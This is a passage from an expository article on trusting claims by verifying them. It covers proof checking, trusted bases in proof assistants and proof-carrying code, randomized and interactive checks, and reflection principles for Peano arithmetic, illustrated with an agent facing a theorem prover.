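# Verifiability as a ground for trust: what an agent that checks proofs can and cannot establish about other reasoners and itself

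## What does it mean to trust only what one can verify?

When verifiability is the ground for trust, an agent accepts a claim because it can check it, regardless of the source's reputation. The agent and the source may each be a person, a program or an AI system. The clearest example is mathematics, where anyone who knows the rules, or even a fairly simple program, can check a proof line by line. Mathematical logic also sets a limit on this kind of trust, which appears when the source reasons exactly as the agent does.

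Some claims are hard to find and easy to check. One of them is the equation

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Cole (1903) describes his search for these two factors in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*. He first checked the natural numbers up to sixteen million for a factor and found none. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, a² − b², which factors as (a − b)(a + b). A set of conditions on remainders narrowed a to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384, and further sifting left x = 287. That gives a = 381,015,982,504 and b = 380,822,274,783, whose difference and sum are the factors. According to a short account by the Mathematical Association of America, Cole presented the result to an audience without speaking, by working out both sides of the equation, and later said it had taken him "three years of Sundays".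 The paper gives no figure for the time.

Checking the result takes 108 single-digit multiplications and a lot of addition. Whoever does that work doesn't need to trust Cole or know how he found the factors, which he could have guessed.

### Two strengths of the principle

Under the weak form of the principle of verifiability, a successful check is sufficient for an agent to accept a claim, whoever made it. Under the strong form, a check is also necessary, so the agent accepts nothing it has not checked. Cole's factors require only the weak form, which lets the agent accept unchecked claims on other grounds.

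The history of the same number shows why someone might want the strong form. In 1644, Marin Mersenne listed 67 among the exponents p for which 2^p − 1 is prime. Édouard Lucas later announced that, according to his long calculations, both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were composite. Cole's factors confirmed that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but Powers (1911), in *The Tenth Perfect Number*, showed that 2^89 − 1 is prime. A reader who trusted Lucas without checking would have gained one true belief and one false one from the same announcement.

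Powers used a test that Lucas had devised. It starts from 4 and repeatedly squares the last term, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder on division by the number under test. For 2^89 − 1 the first remainder of zero appears at the 88th term, which by Lucas's theorem proves that the number is prime. Powers printed the 87th term as −35,184,372,088,832, which is −2^45. Its square is 2^90, and 2^90 − 2 is twice 2^89 − 1, so the remainder is zero. Anyone can check that last step in a minute, but doing so doesn't confirm the 86 steps before it.

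The test also gives better evidence that a number is prime than that it is composite. Powers reports Lucas's remark that a slip anywhere in the calculation would keep the zero from appearing, so a zero is good evidence that the work was right. If the calculation never reaches zero, either the number is composite or there was a slip. Cole supposed that Lucas had used this test for 67 and 89. If so, one arithmetical mistake would account for the false announcement.

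Yet a reader who follows the strong form can miss true results. Lucas had also announced, in 1876, that 2^127 − 1 is prime, and he admitted a year later that he had verified it only once. Powers left the number out of his list of those proved prime so far. Archibald, in *Mersenne's Numbers*, dates the independent check, by E. Fauquembergue, to 1914. Lucas was right this time, so a reader who waited for that check went without a true result for 38 years. Mathematicians often cannot wait for a check. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) observes that a mathematician often has no access to the proof of a result and must still form a belief about it by indirect means. The strong form rules out relying on such means, so it does not answer the separate question of what could justify doing so.

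Trusting a source also differs from accepting one checked output. Someone who checks Cole's product learns that his two factors are correct, but learns nothing about the next number he might have announced. Trusting Cole would mean accepting the general statement that whatever he announces is true, including announcements he has not made yet. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on agents that reason purely by logic, uses "trust" in this general sense. One such agent trusts another when it can formally prove that the conclusions of the other's reasoning will be true.

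Software for formal mathematics separates trusting a source from checking a proof for practical reasons. *About Trust and Proof* (2024) describes a framework that records which theorem prover claims to have proved which theorem, and from which context. Users who trust another prover can accept its theorems without rechecking the proofs, and other users can recheck them. The record is useful to both groups, but only those who recheck can accept a theorem without relying on the prover that claimed it.

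### Formal systems, proofs and truth

Multiplication can check only a narrow range of claims. To check claims of every sort in mathematics, logicians use a formal system, which consists of a fixed language, a set of axioms (statements accepted without proof), and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. A common rule allows the step from "φ" and "if φ, then ψ" to "ψ", where the Greek letters stand for any statements of the language. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line is the theorem. A mechanical procedure can therefore determine whether a given text is a proof, however hard it was to write. A prover is any person, program or AI system that produces a claim and its proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules.

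The standard formal system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", and symbols for addition, multiplication and equality. The number 2 is SS0. The axioms state that zero comes next after no number and that different numbers have different successors. Further axioms fix addition and multiplication step by step. PA also has an axiom of induction for each property that its language can express: if zero has the property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. Here is a complete proof in PA, with the pure logic shortened a little, that 1 + 1 = 2:

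1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), by the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y).
2. S0 + 0 = S0, by the axiom x + 0 = x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 1 and 2, by putting equals for equals.

Every true equation between particular numbers has a proof of this kind, only longer. This includes Cole's equation, once 2^67 is written as repeated multiplication.

Checking that a text is a proof in a formal system does not establish that its last line is true. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system is always consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, PA without induction still proves 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and every further instance, but it does not prove the general law that 0 + x = x for all x. One can therefore add the axiom "for some x, 0 +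 x is not x" without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent, but its new axiom is false of the natural numbers, so a checker for this system would accept proofs of a false statement even though it worked flawlessly.

The example also shows what "stronger" and "weaker" mean. One system is stronger than another when it proves everything the other proves and something more. PA is stronger than PA without induction, and the usual axioms of set theory, which can support most of mathematics, are stronger than PA in what they prove about numbers. Strength in this sense does not depend on speed or ingenuity. A brilliant prover and a slow one that both work in PA can reach the same theorems in principle, although the slow one may never get to most of them.

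### Having a proof, and knowing that there is one

Statements and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so each can be given a code number. Kurt Gödel used this device in 1931 to express claims about proofs in the language of arithmetic. The language of PA has a formula Proves(p, f), which holds when p is the code of a proof and f is the code of the statement it proves. If f is the code of φ, then "there is a number p such that Proves(p, f)" is an arithmetical statement that φ has a proof. Logicians write this statement as □φ, adding a subscript to name the system when more than one is under discussion, as in □_PA φ.

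We can use this notation to distinguish three situations that ordinary speech conflates. An agent that reasons in PA may have the text of a proof of φ and be able to go through it. It may know that a proof of φ exists without having one, which means that it has proved □φ. Or it may know that φ is true, so it can use φ as a line in its own reasoning and build on it.

An agent that has a proof of φ and accepts PA's axioms can establish both φ and □φ. It arrives at φ by copying the proof into its own reasoning, and at □φ by confirming that the text is a proof. An agent might instead know only that a proof exists. Similarly, Lucas's test can show that a number is composite without producing a factor. This matters little for the test, because "composite" just means that factors exist. The gap between □φ and φ is wider, because □φ is about strings of symbols that follow certain rules, while φ may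 be about prime numbers, or about whether a certain program ever halts.

Someone reasoning outside PA can conclude that φ is true if PA proves φ (written □φ) and PA is sound. An agent reasoning inside PA needs some basis for the premise that PA is sound. It would like to use the statement "if □φ, then φ". Löb's theorem (1955) characterizes which statements of this form PA can prove.

### The prover with a display

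*Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an essay on trust between reasoners, illustrates the question with a story based on a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's work on AI systems that modify themselves. An agent that uses Peano arithmetic (PA) for its mathematical reasoning comes upon an automated theorem prover. The agent carefully establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a statement only when it has just completed a formal proof of that statement. The display now shows a lemma, A, that the agent badly needs. The agent might need A because it takes an action only after proving it safe, and it can already prove that if A is true, then action X is safe.

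If the machine printed the proof along with the lemma A, the weak form of the principle would be enough, because the agent could check the proof, accept A, and act. But the machine displays only the lemma. From what the agent has established about the machine, it can prove that a PA proof of A exists, written □A. To use the lemma, the agent needs A itself, so the question is whether it may infer A from □A.

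The argument for accepting A is that the agent would have accepted it if it had found the same proof itself, and the machine followed the same rules. Refusing would mean treating a proof differently depending on whether the agent or the machine checked it. The argument against is that the agent has checked the machine but has not checked A. To accept A because the machine proved it, the agent must rely on a general belief that whatever PA proves is true, and it does not yet have a proof of that belief.

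The difficulty can arise with a single machine. A commenter on the essay imagines a program that finds a proof of some statement, writes to the hard disk only that a proof exists, and shuts down. On restarting, the program reads the note. The strong form does not readily settle whether the program has checked the statement "for itself", because it was framed for an agent and its sources, and here the source is the program's own earlier run.

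Another commenter objects that any real prover has some chance of error, which would undermine the logical set-up. A respondent in the same discussion concedes that a real reasoner would need probabilities to make such inferences, but defends the idealised case because deductive logic is well understood, while reasoning with probabilities about logical statements is not, and nobody has shown that using probabilities removes the problem. This defence is reasonable as far as it goes, because any trouble the agent has with a perfect prover cannot come from the prover's mistakes.

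### What a check takes for granted

Even an agent that insists on seeing the proof leaves some things unchecked. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines being handed computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, and divides the problem of believing it into two questions. The first is whether the files contain a proof in the stated formal system, which a machine can check. The second is whether the statement they prove is really Fermat's last theorem. Pollack argues that no machine can answer this, because it requires comparing the formal statement with an informal idea in people's heads.

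The machine's answer to the first question is useful only if the rules are good and the checker follows them. Pollack starts from a logic that the reader already believes is consistent and suited to the theorem. Checking the proof does not justify that belief, and the system with the false axiom about 0 + x shows what can go wrong without it. The checker also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a physical machine, any of which may have faults. Even a person checking Cole's product by hand may forget to carry a digit.

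The need to read the statement correctly is easier to overlook. Cole's multiplication shows that 2^67 − 1 is composite but not that the two factors are prime, so a reader who takes the equation for a complete factorization has accepted a further claim without checking it. In a formal proof, the misreading often involves a definition. Pollack notes that once a trusted checker has passed a proof, the reader can skip its intermediate steps but must still read the theorem, the assumptions and every definition on which the theorem's wording depends. The reader must also understand how the printed characters correspond to the internal structure the program works on, or the checker's verdict is worthless to that reader. The agent in front of the display must likewise know that the characters it sees stand for the lemma that the prover proved.

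Taken literally, the strong form is too strict. An agent that accepted nothing unchecked could not accept the verdict of its own checker, and a second checker would have the same problem. In a workable version, the agent names in advance what it relies on without a check, and requires a check for everything else. What it relies on unchecked is its trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be valid. Pollack would keep the checker in that base small enough that a person can read the whole program and understand why it accepts only real proofs.

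## How can a simple checker vouch for a prover it could not match?

A proof checker does not repeat the search that produced a proof. It reads the finished text and compares each line with a fixed list of rules, so a short program can confirm the work of a prover that it could never replace. Suppose the formal system's only rule of inference is modus ponens, the step from "φ" and "if φ, then ψ" to "ψ". The checker then works as follows:

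1. Read the next line.
2. If the line is an axiom, accept it and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, look among the accepted lines for some statement X and for the statement "if X, then this line". If both are there, accept the line and return to step 1.
4. If the line passes neither test, reject the whole text.
5. When no lines remain, confirm that the last one is the statement claimed.

A small system for reasoning with "if … then", written →, shows the procedure at work. It has two axiom schemes, which are patterns that give an axiom whenever one puts statements in place of the capital letters:

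- K: A → (B → A)
- S: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Neither pattern yields "p → p" directly, but five lines suffice to prove it:

1. (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p))
2. p → ((p → p) → p)
3. (p → (p → p)) → (p → p)
4. p → (p → p)
5. p → p

The checker accepts line 1 as scheme S with p for A, p → p for B, and p for C. Line 2 is scheme K with p for A and p → p for B. Line 3 fits neither scheme, but line 1 has the form "line 2 → line 3", so modus ponens gives line 3. Line 4 is scheme K with p for both letters. Line 3 has the form "line 4 → line 5", so modus ponens gives line 5, the statement claimed. If a careless or dishonest prover had written p → (p → q) as line 4, the checker would have stopped there. Scheme K requires the first and last statements to be the same, scheme S requires a first part longer than p, and modus ponens does not produce this line from the earlier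 ones.

The checker works by comparing strings of symbols. If the prover notes beside each line which rule and which earlier lines it used, checking time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Without these notes, the checker has to search the earlier lines for a pair that justifies the current one, which takes longer but always ends.

Finding the five lines is harder. A prover that works backwards from p → p needs some X for which it can prove both X and X → (p → p), and the rules do not limit what X can be. A short program could eventually find every theorem of PA by going through all possible texts in order of length, but it would take far too long to be useful. It would also run forever on a statement that PA does not prove, and no program can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Provers that people use are therefore large. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003)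 write in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that one can always add features to such a prover until it proves the theorems one wants, and that this makes it difficult to trust fully.

The checker's verdict depends only on the text and the rules, so it is the same whether the prover was careful, lucky or lying. A hostile prover can still waste the checker's time with an enormous text, prove a different theorem that resembles the one claimed, or exploit a programming error in the checker. A rejection is little evidence that the claim is false, since the claim may have a valid proof that this prover did not supply.

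### From the proof script to the full derivation

Almost everyone who writes formal proofs uses a proof assistant, a program that turns fairly high-level instructions into detailed steps. The instructions call on search procedures known as tactics, which may be long and obscure. Pollack observes that a reader can check the result without understanding any of them. The assistant can write out the complete derivation, and a separate program that does no searching can check it.

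This indirect approach helps only if the checker is easier to understand than the proofs. Pollack repeats a comment by J Moore, one of the makers of the theorem prover NQTHM. Until someone used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a proof gradually, as colleagues read, discuss and reuse it, whereas they can accept a machine's verdict on faith or not at all. Pollack agrees with this account of mathematicians but rejects the conclusion about machines. Readers can study and criticise a small checker and run the same proof through other checkers, so confidence in a machine's verdict can also build gradually. Checking settles only whether the text is a proof, and readers must still judge what it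 proves.

### Stored proofs and protected theorems

A proof assistant's kernel is the only part that decides whether a proof is accepted. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) compares two ways designers keep errors in the rest of the software from producing false theorems.

One way is to store the full low-level proof so that a small independent program can recheck it. This is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. According to the notes *On Kernel Size*, Henk Barendregt coined the term in 1997 and asked that people be able to verify the checker "by hand". Someone who completely distrusts the supplied proof can write their own checker, and then needs to trust only that program, the machine that runs it and the logic.

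Stored proofs take up space. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a shared computer that could address little more than a megabyte, and proofs easily filled it. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the steps. The kernel defines a protected type of data called "theorem", and only the kernel's own functions can create an object of that type. For the small system above, three functions would be enough:

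- K(A, B) returns the theorem A → (B → A).
- S(A, B, C) returns the theorem that scheme S gives for these statements.
- MP(s, t) takes two theorems, checks that t has the form s → u, and returns the theorem u. If t has any other form, it reports an error.

The proof of p → p is then the expression MP(K(p, p), MP(K(p, p → p), S(p, p → p, p))). The computer evaluates it from the inside out, produces the same five statements, and keeps only the last. A faulty tactic may fail or produce a theorem nobody wanted, but it can make theorems only by calling the kernel's functions, because the programming language blocks every other way.

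Paulson notes that storing proofs can still easily exhaust a computer's memory, because proofs have grown along with computers. The LCF design avoids this problem, but it leaves no certificate for anyone else to check, so a sceptic must trust the kernel. An outsider who sees only the final theorem is therefore in much the same position as the agent in front of the display. To check the theorem, the outsider can obtain the script and run it on a trusted copy of the kernel, which goes through every step again.

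With either design, Paulson also wants a proof script that people can read. A mathematician who distrusts computers gains nothing from a protected type or an independent checker, since both are computer code. A readable proof can also reveal a wrong definition when its steps don't follow the expected reasoning.

### Code that arrives with a proof

Computer security is a severe test of verifiability, because the prover may be an attacker. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient checks the proof and runs the program only if the check succeeds. The recipient does not need to know who wrote the program or which compiler produced it.

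Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest checker that could do this for a real machine, the Sparc processor. A program there is a list of whole numbers, each of which encodes an instruction. The theorem to prove is that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. To state it, the designers describe a state of the machine by the contents r of its registers and m of its memory, and define when one state leads to the next. An instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the result in register 1, for example, leads from (r, m) to (r′, m′) when

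r′(1) = r(2) + r(3), r′(x) = r(x) for every other x, and m′ = m.

The full definition also moves the machine on to its next instruction. A state about to execute an illegal instruction has no next state, and the designers can treat forbidden memory accesses the same way. A program is then safe if, wherever in memory it starts, every state it can reach has a next state.

The trusted base for all this comes to 2,668 lines:

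| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic, including the axioms | 295 |
| Encoding and meaning of Sparc instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Checker, written in the language C | 803 |

Only 167 lines of the checker compare proof steps with the rules. More than half of the checker, 428 lines, is a parser, which translates readable definitions into the form that the checker uses. The designers could have left out the parser and supplied the definitions in that internal form, but people would then have had to read 22,270 table entries. They also let the checker do simple arithmetic, which took 55 lines but avoided listing millions of facts such as 456 + 25 = 481 as axioms. In both cases they made the program longer so that people would have less unreadable material to take on trust.

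The largest part of the base, 1,570 lines, describes the machine and defines "safe". Someone has to read those lines and judge them correct, which raises Pollack's question about what a theorem means. An attacker who could alter them would not need to fool the checker, because they could supply a valid proof of a harmless but irrelevant theorem.

For comparison, Appel and colleagues put the trusted base of several systems for running Java programs at between 50,000 and 200,000 lines, and that of an earlier proof-carrying system at 36,000. They also cite an estimate that early Java-enabled web browsers had one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the Java systems would contain roughly 17 to 67 such bugs and the small checker's base about one. The rate comes from quite different software, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much a smaller base helps.

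Despite its small size, the checker took only 9.4 seconds on a 1-gigahertz computer to check the steps of a proof that ran to 287,285 lines when written out in full. Pollack considers it unlikely that a compiler fault would make a checker accept a bad proof. The checker's designers disagree, because an attacker can study the compiler, look for a fault, and design a proof to exploit it. Their checker compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough that a determined person could read them all and leave the compiler out of the trusted base.

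### Proofs too long to read

Checking a proof takes little computation relative to the proof's length, but some proofs are enormous. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) describes one that takes up almost 200 terabytes. It concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, but this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

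The two halves of this result need very different certificates. A suitable division of the numbers up to 7,824 is its own certificate, which a computer can check in a second. Showing that no division works up to 7,825 requires ruling out every possible division. Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. For each triple, they required that its three variables be neither all true nor all false. They then split the problem into a million cases, and a program derived a contradiction in each. A checker confirmed the contradictions and that the million cases covered every possibility.

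The program that translated the problem into these variables had only 19 lines, so people could inspect it directly. The checker works on the translated problem, so a mistake in those lines would have produced a valid proof about a different problem.

Solving the problem took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking the proof took less than half that, about 16,000. Since the 200-terabyte proof is too large to share, Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how to divide the problem into cases. With it, anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours and check it in another 16,000. The total, about 29,000 hours, is not much less than solving the problem took originally.

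One especially cautious check took more processor time than the search. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that a formally verified checker took 2,608 days of processor time to go through the million cases, while regenerating the proof for it took 508. But the checker needed little memory, never more than 67 megabytes.

The two groups are interchangeable, so we can assume that 2,520 is in the first. In every suitable division up to 7,824, the first group then contains 5,180 and 5,865, and the second contains 625 and 7,800. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 cannot join either group. A reader can check these two equations by hand, but a computer is needed to show that every suitable division places the four numbers this way. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

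How long a proof has to be also depends on the formal system. Gödel's coding of statements as numbers makes it possible to write a statement in the language of PA that amounts to this:

"PA has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex of symbols."

A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Suppose the statement were false. Then PA would have a proof of it shorter than a googolplex. Checking this proof is a finite calculation that PA can carry out, so PA would also prove that the short proof exists, and hence that the statement is false. PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the statement is true.

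That argument takes a few lines, and one can turn it into a short formal proof in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". PA alone can also prove the statement, by going through every text shorter than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of it. But if PA is consistent, the statement is true, so any proof of it in PA has at least a googolplex symbols, too many for any checker to read.

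Gödel announced a more general result in 1936. It compares each system in a sequence with the next, starting with PA, then second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers, then third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, and so on. Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* gives the exact statement. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a theorem of the lower system that has a proof of n steps in the next system up, for some n, but no proof of f(n) steps or fewer in the lower one. Gödel never published a proof. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave what he describes as the first publicly known one.

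An agent that accepts only proofs in a weak system therefore has to check longer proofs, and some theorems provable in that system have proofs too long for it to check. Accepting stronger axioms can make those proofs short enough, but the axioms then become part of the agent's trusted base.

### Checks that use random choices

An agent can also shorten a check by giving up certainty. Suppose a prover claims to have multiplied two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. To multiply A by B, one combines each row of A with each column of B: multiply the entries in pairs and add the results. Take

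A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50]. The prover claims that it is C = [19 22; 43 51], with one wrong entry.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for such claims in 1977. The checker tosses a coin for each column, records the results as a list r of zeros and ones, and compares A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list is much less work than multiplying two matrices. If the tosses give r = (1, 1), then Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94), so the checker rejects the claim. If they give r = (1, 0), then Br = (5, 7), and A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error.

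The wrong entry is in the second column, so the checker notices it exactly when the second toss is a one. That happens for (0, 1) and (1, 1) but not for (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the chance of a miss is 1/2. The chance is never higher, however many entries are wrong. If every toss is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that toss from zero to one changes the comparison in the entry's row by the size of the error, so the checker can miss the error for at most one of the two outcomes.

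The test never rejects a correct product. The checker can repeat it with new tosses, and each round at least halves the chance of missing an error, so after 20 rounds that chance is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, whereas multiplying the matrices the ordinary way takes a billion.

In this test the prover sends one answer and the checker works alone. In an interactive proof, the two exchange messages, and the checker uses random choices to decide what to ask. Consider the claim that exactly three of the four ways to assign 0 or 1 to x and y make "x or y" true, with 1 standing for true. The polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so the claim is that its four values add up to 3. The exchange uses remainders on division by a prime number, here 101:

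1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for x and confirms that 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 40, for which x + 1 gives 41. The prover sends the original polynomial with 40 in place of x, which is 40 − 39y. The checker confirms that its values for y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 40 + 1 = 41.
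3. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7, and calculates x + y − xy itself for 40 and 7. The result agrees with 40 − 39 · 7, so the checker accepts.

If the prover had claimed a total of 4, it would have needed a false expression in step 1. The checker accepts only expressions of the form ax + b, and two different ones agree for at most one value of x, so the false expression would match the true one at the random number with probability at most 1/101. If it didn't match, the prover would have to justify another false total in step 2, again with at most a 1/101 chance of success. Over both rounds, a false claim passes with probability at most 2/101, and a larger prime makes this as small as one likes.

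With two variables, the checker could have done the count itself. With 100 variables, the prover still has to count over 2^100 assignments, but the checker needs only 100 rounds of exchange and then one calculation with the polynomial.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a fast checker, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Fast" and "reasonable" here mean that time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast checker can therefore confirm answers to problems whose conventional proofs may be exponentially long, if it can question a powerful enough prover.

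In return, the checker gets a bound on the probability that a wrong answer passes, which is easy to misread as the probability that an answer that passed is wrong. A wrong matrix product passes 20 rounds of Freivalds' test with a probability of at most about one in a million. The probability that a product that passed is wrong also depends on how likely an error was before the test. The bound itself has an ordinary mathematical proof, but it applies only if the checker carries out the test correctly.

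The trusted base also includes the source of randomness. A prover that knew in advance that the tosses would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C. Pollack argues that a written record of a random check convinces nobody who was not there, since the prover may have chosen the tosses to suit the result. Anyone can recheck a stored proof of p → p, but an agent that wants the assurance of a random check has to toss the coins itself.

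## When can one formal system certify everything another proves?

Each check described so far covers one claim and requires a proof, a certificate, or an exchange with the prover. The agent in front of the display has none of these, so it needs the general premise that whatever the machine's formal system proves is true. If it can prove this premise, it can accept every lemma on the display without seeing the proofs.

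Call the machine's system S. The premise then becomes a list with one entry for each statement φ in the language of S:

if □_S φ, then φ.

This list is the reflection principle for S, and a system T certifies S when T proves every entry. Harrison's *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995) credits the name to Solomon Feferman, who wanted each new set of axioms to express "a certain trust" in the set before it. If φ is 0 = 1, the entry is "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to saying that S does not prove 0 = 1. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that certifies S also proves that S is consistent.

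Logicians call this the local reflection principle, because each entry concerns a single statement. It can fall short when the conclusion is about all numbers. Suppose an agent has proved that PA without induction, which lacks the general law 0 + n = n, proves each instance of it. The local principle lets the agent conclude that 0 + 5 = 5, or any other single equation, but a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many entries. The uniform reflection principle has an entry for each property φ(n):

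for every n, if □_S φ(n), then φ(n).

This form gives the agent the general law in one step. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) defines soundness in this uniform form for a machine that may act only after verifying some condition.

### Why everything PA proves is true

Mathematicians have a standard argument that PA is sound. It goes through a proof line by line:

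1. Every axiom of PA is true. This includes the induction axioms, since counting up from zero reaches every number.
2. The rules of inference preserve truth. For example, if "φ" and "if φ, then ψ" are both true, so is "ψ".
3. Suppose all the lines before line n are true. Line n is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so it is true as well.
4. By induction on n, every line is true, including the last.

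The argument doesn't depend on the details of any particular proof, so it covers all of them. But it uses induction on the property "line n is true", and a formal system can use that property only if its language can express it. The system would need a formula True(x) such that, for each statement φ, it can prove that True holds of the code of φ exactly when φ holds.

Alfred Tarski showed that PA's language has no formula True that holds of exactly the true sentences in that language. If it had one, Gödel's coding would give a sentence L that amounts to "True does not hold of this sentence". L would then be true exactly when True does not hold of it, which contradicts the definition of True. This is also why the reflection principle has to be a list. With a truth formula, the single sentence "everything S proves is true" would be enough. Harrison calls this the global form, and PA cannot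 express it about itself.

Set theory can define truth for arithmetical statements. An equation between particular numbers is true if both sides have the same value, "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are, and "for every x, φ(x)" is true if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true. The last clause depends on infinitely many simpler statements. Set theory can collect all the true arithmetical statements into one infinite set, whereas PA's only objects are numbers, each of which codes a finite amount of information. With truth defined, the four steps above can be carried out as a proof in set theory, so set theory certifies PA.

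### PA and its finite fragments

PA cannot define truth for its whole language, but for any fixed limit on complexity, it has a formula that defines truth for statements within that limit. A statement's complexity here is the number of times it switches between "for every number" and "there is a number". The formulas get longer as the limit rises.

The proof of a simple statement can pass through lines too complicated for a limited truth formula to cover. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s how to remove such detours from a proof in pure logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018), the rearranged proof contains only parts of its assumptions and its conclusion. If the assumptions come from a fixed finite list of PA's axioms, the list and the conclusion limit the complexity of every line. A truth formula for that limit then covers the whole proof, and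 PA can carry out the soundness argument. PA can therefore certify every system whose axioms are a finite selection of PA's.

Any proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so it lies within a fragment that PA certifies. PA still does not certify itself this way, because it proves each fragment sound separately and has no single proof that covers them all. If the machine also printed which axioms it had used, the agent at the display could prove that fragment sound in PA alone and accept the lemma without seeing the proof.

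### One step above the prover

If the machine prints only the lemma, the agent can add what it lacks. Let PA₁ be PA plus the reflection principle for PA. This system certifies PA trivially, since the entries it has to prove are among its axioms. An agent that reasons in PA₁ can now use the lemma A:

1. □_PA A, because A is on the display and the machine displays only statements it has proved in PA.
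2. If □_PA A, then A. This is an axiom of PA₁.
3. A, from lines 1 and 2.
4. If A, then action X is safe. The agent had already proved this.
5. Action X is safe, from lines 3 and 4.

Weaver describes what happens without line 2. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system as the machine. When the assistant reports a theorem, the machine must fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. Sometimes the proof is too long to check.

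One such case is the statement G, "PA has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex of symbols". An agent can quickly show that PA proves G, because PA either has a proof of G below that length or can prove that there is none, which is what G states. In PA₁, G then follows in one more line, so the agent doesn't need to write out the enormous proof.

The agent loses its advantage if the machine also moves up to PA₁. The display then shows only that PA₁ proves A, but the agent's axioms cover only proofs in PA. The agent can respond by moving to PA₂, which is PA₁ plus the reflection principle for PA₁, and so on. Each stage is strictly stronger than the one before, because no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

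Adding reflection principles in this way is safe if the starting system is sound. If everything PA proves is true, then every instance of its reflection principle is true, so PA₁ is sound, and the same reasoning applies to PA₂. Consistency alone is not enough. Harrison's example adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, so is the enlarged system, although its new axiom is false. But adding the further axiom "the enlarged system is consistent" produces a contradiction, because the enlarged system contains PA and so can be consistent only if PA is.

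### How far can the climb go?

In 1939 Alan Turing extended the sequence beyond the finite stages. The first stage after them, PA_ω, has the axioms of every PA_n. PA_{ω+1} adds the reflection principle for PA_ω, and the construction can continue from there. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) review the results in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. Turing proved that any true statement of the form "every number has property P" can be proved at some stage at position ω + 1, provided P is decidable (a finite calculation settles whether a given number has it). He conjectured that every true arithmetical statement could be proved at some stage. In 1962 Feferman refuted this for the local reflection principle, which Turing had used, and proved it for the uniform one.

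This looks like a way to reach every truth about numbers by repeatedly affirming trust in PA, but it isn't. To state the reflection principle for a system with infinitely many axioms, one needs a formula that picks the axioms out, and different formulas can pick out the same ones. Take Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and describe a system as follows:

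"Its axioms are those of PA and, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, also 0 = 1."

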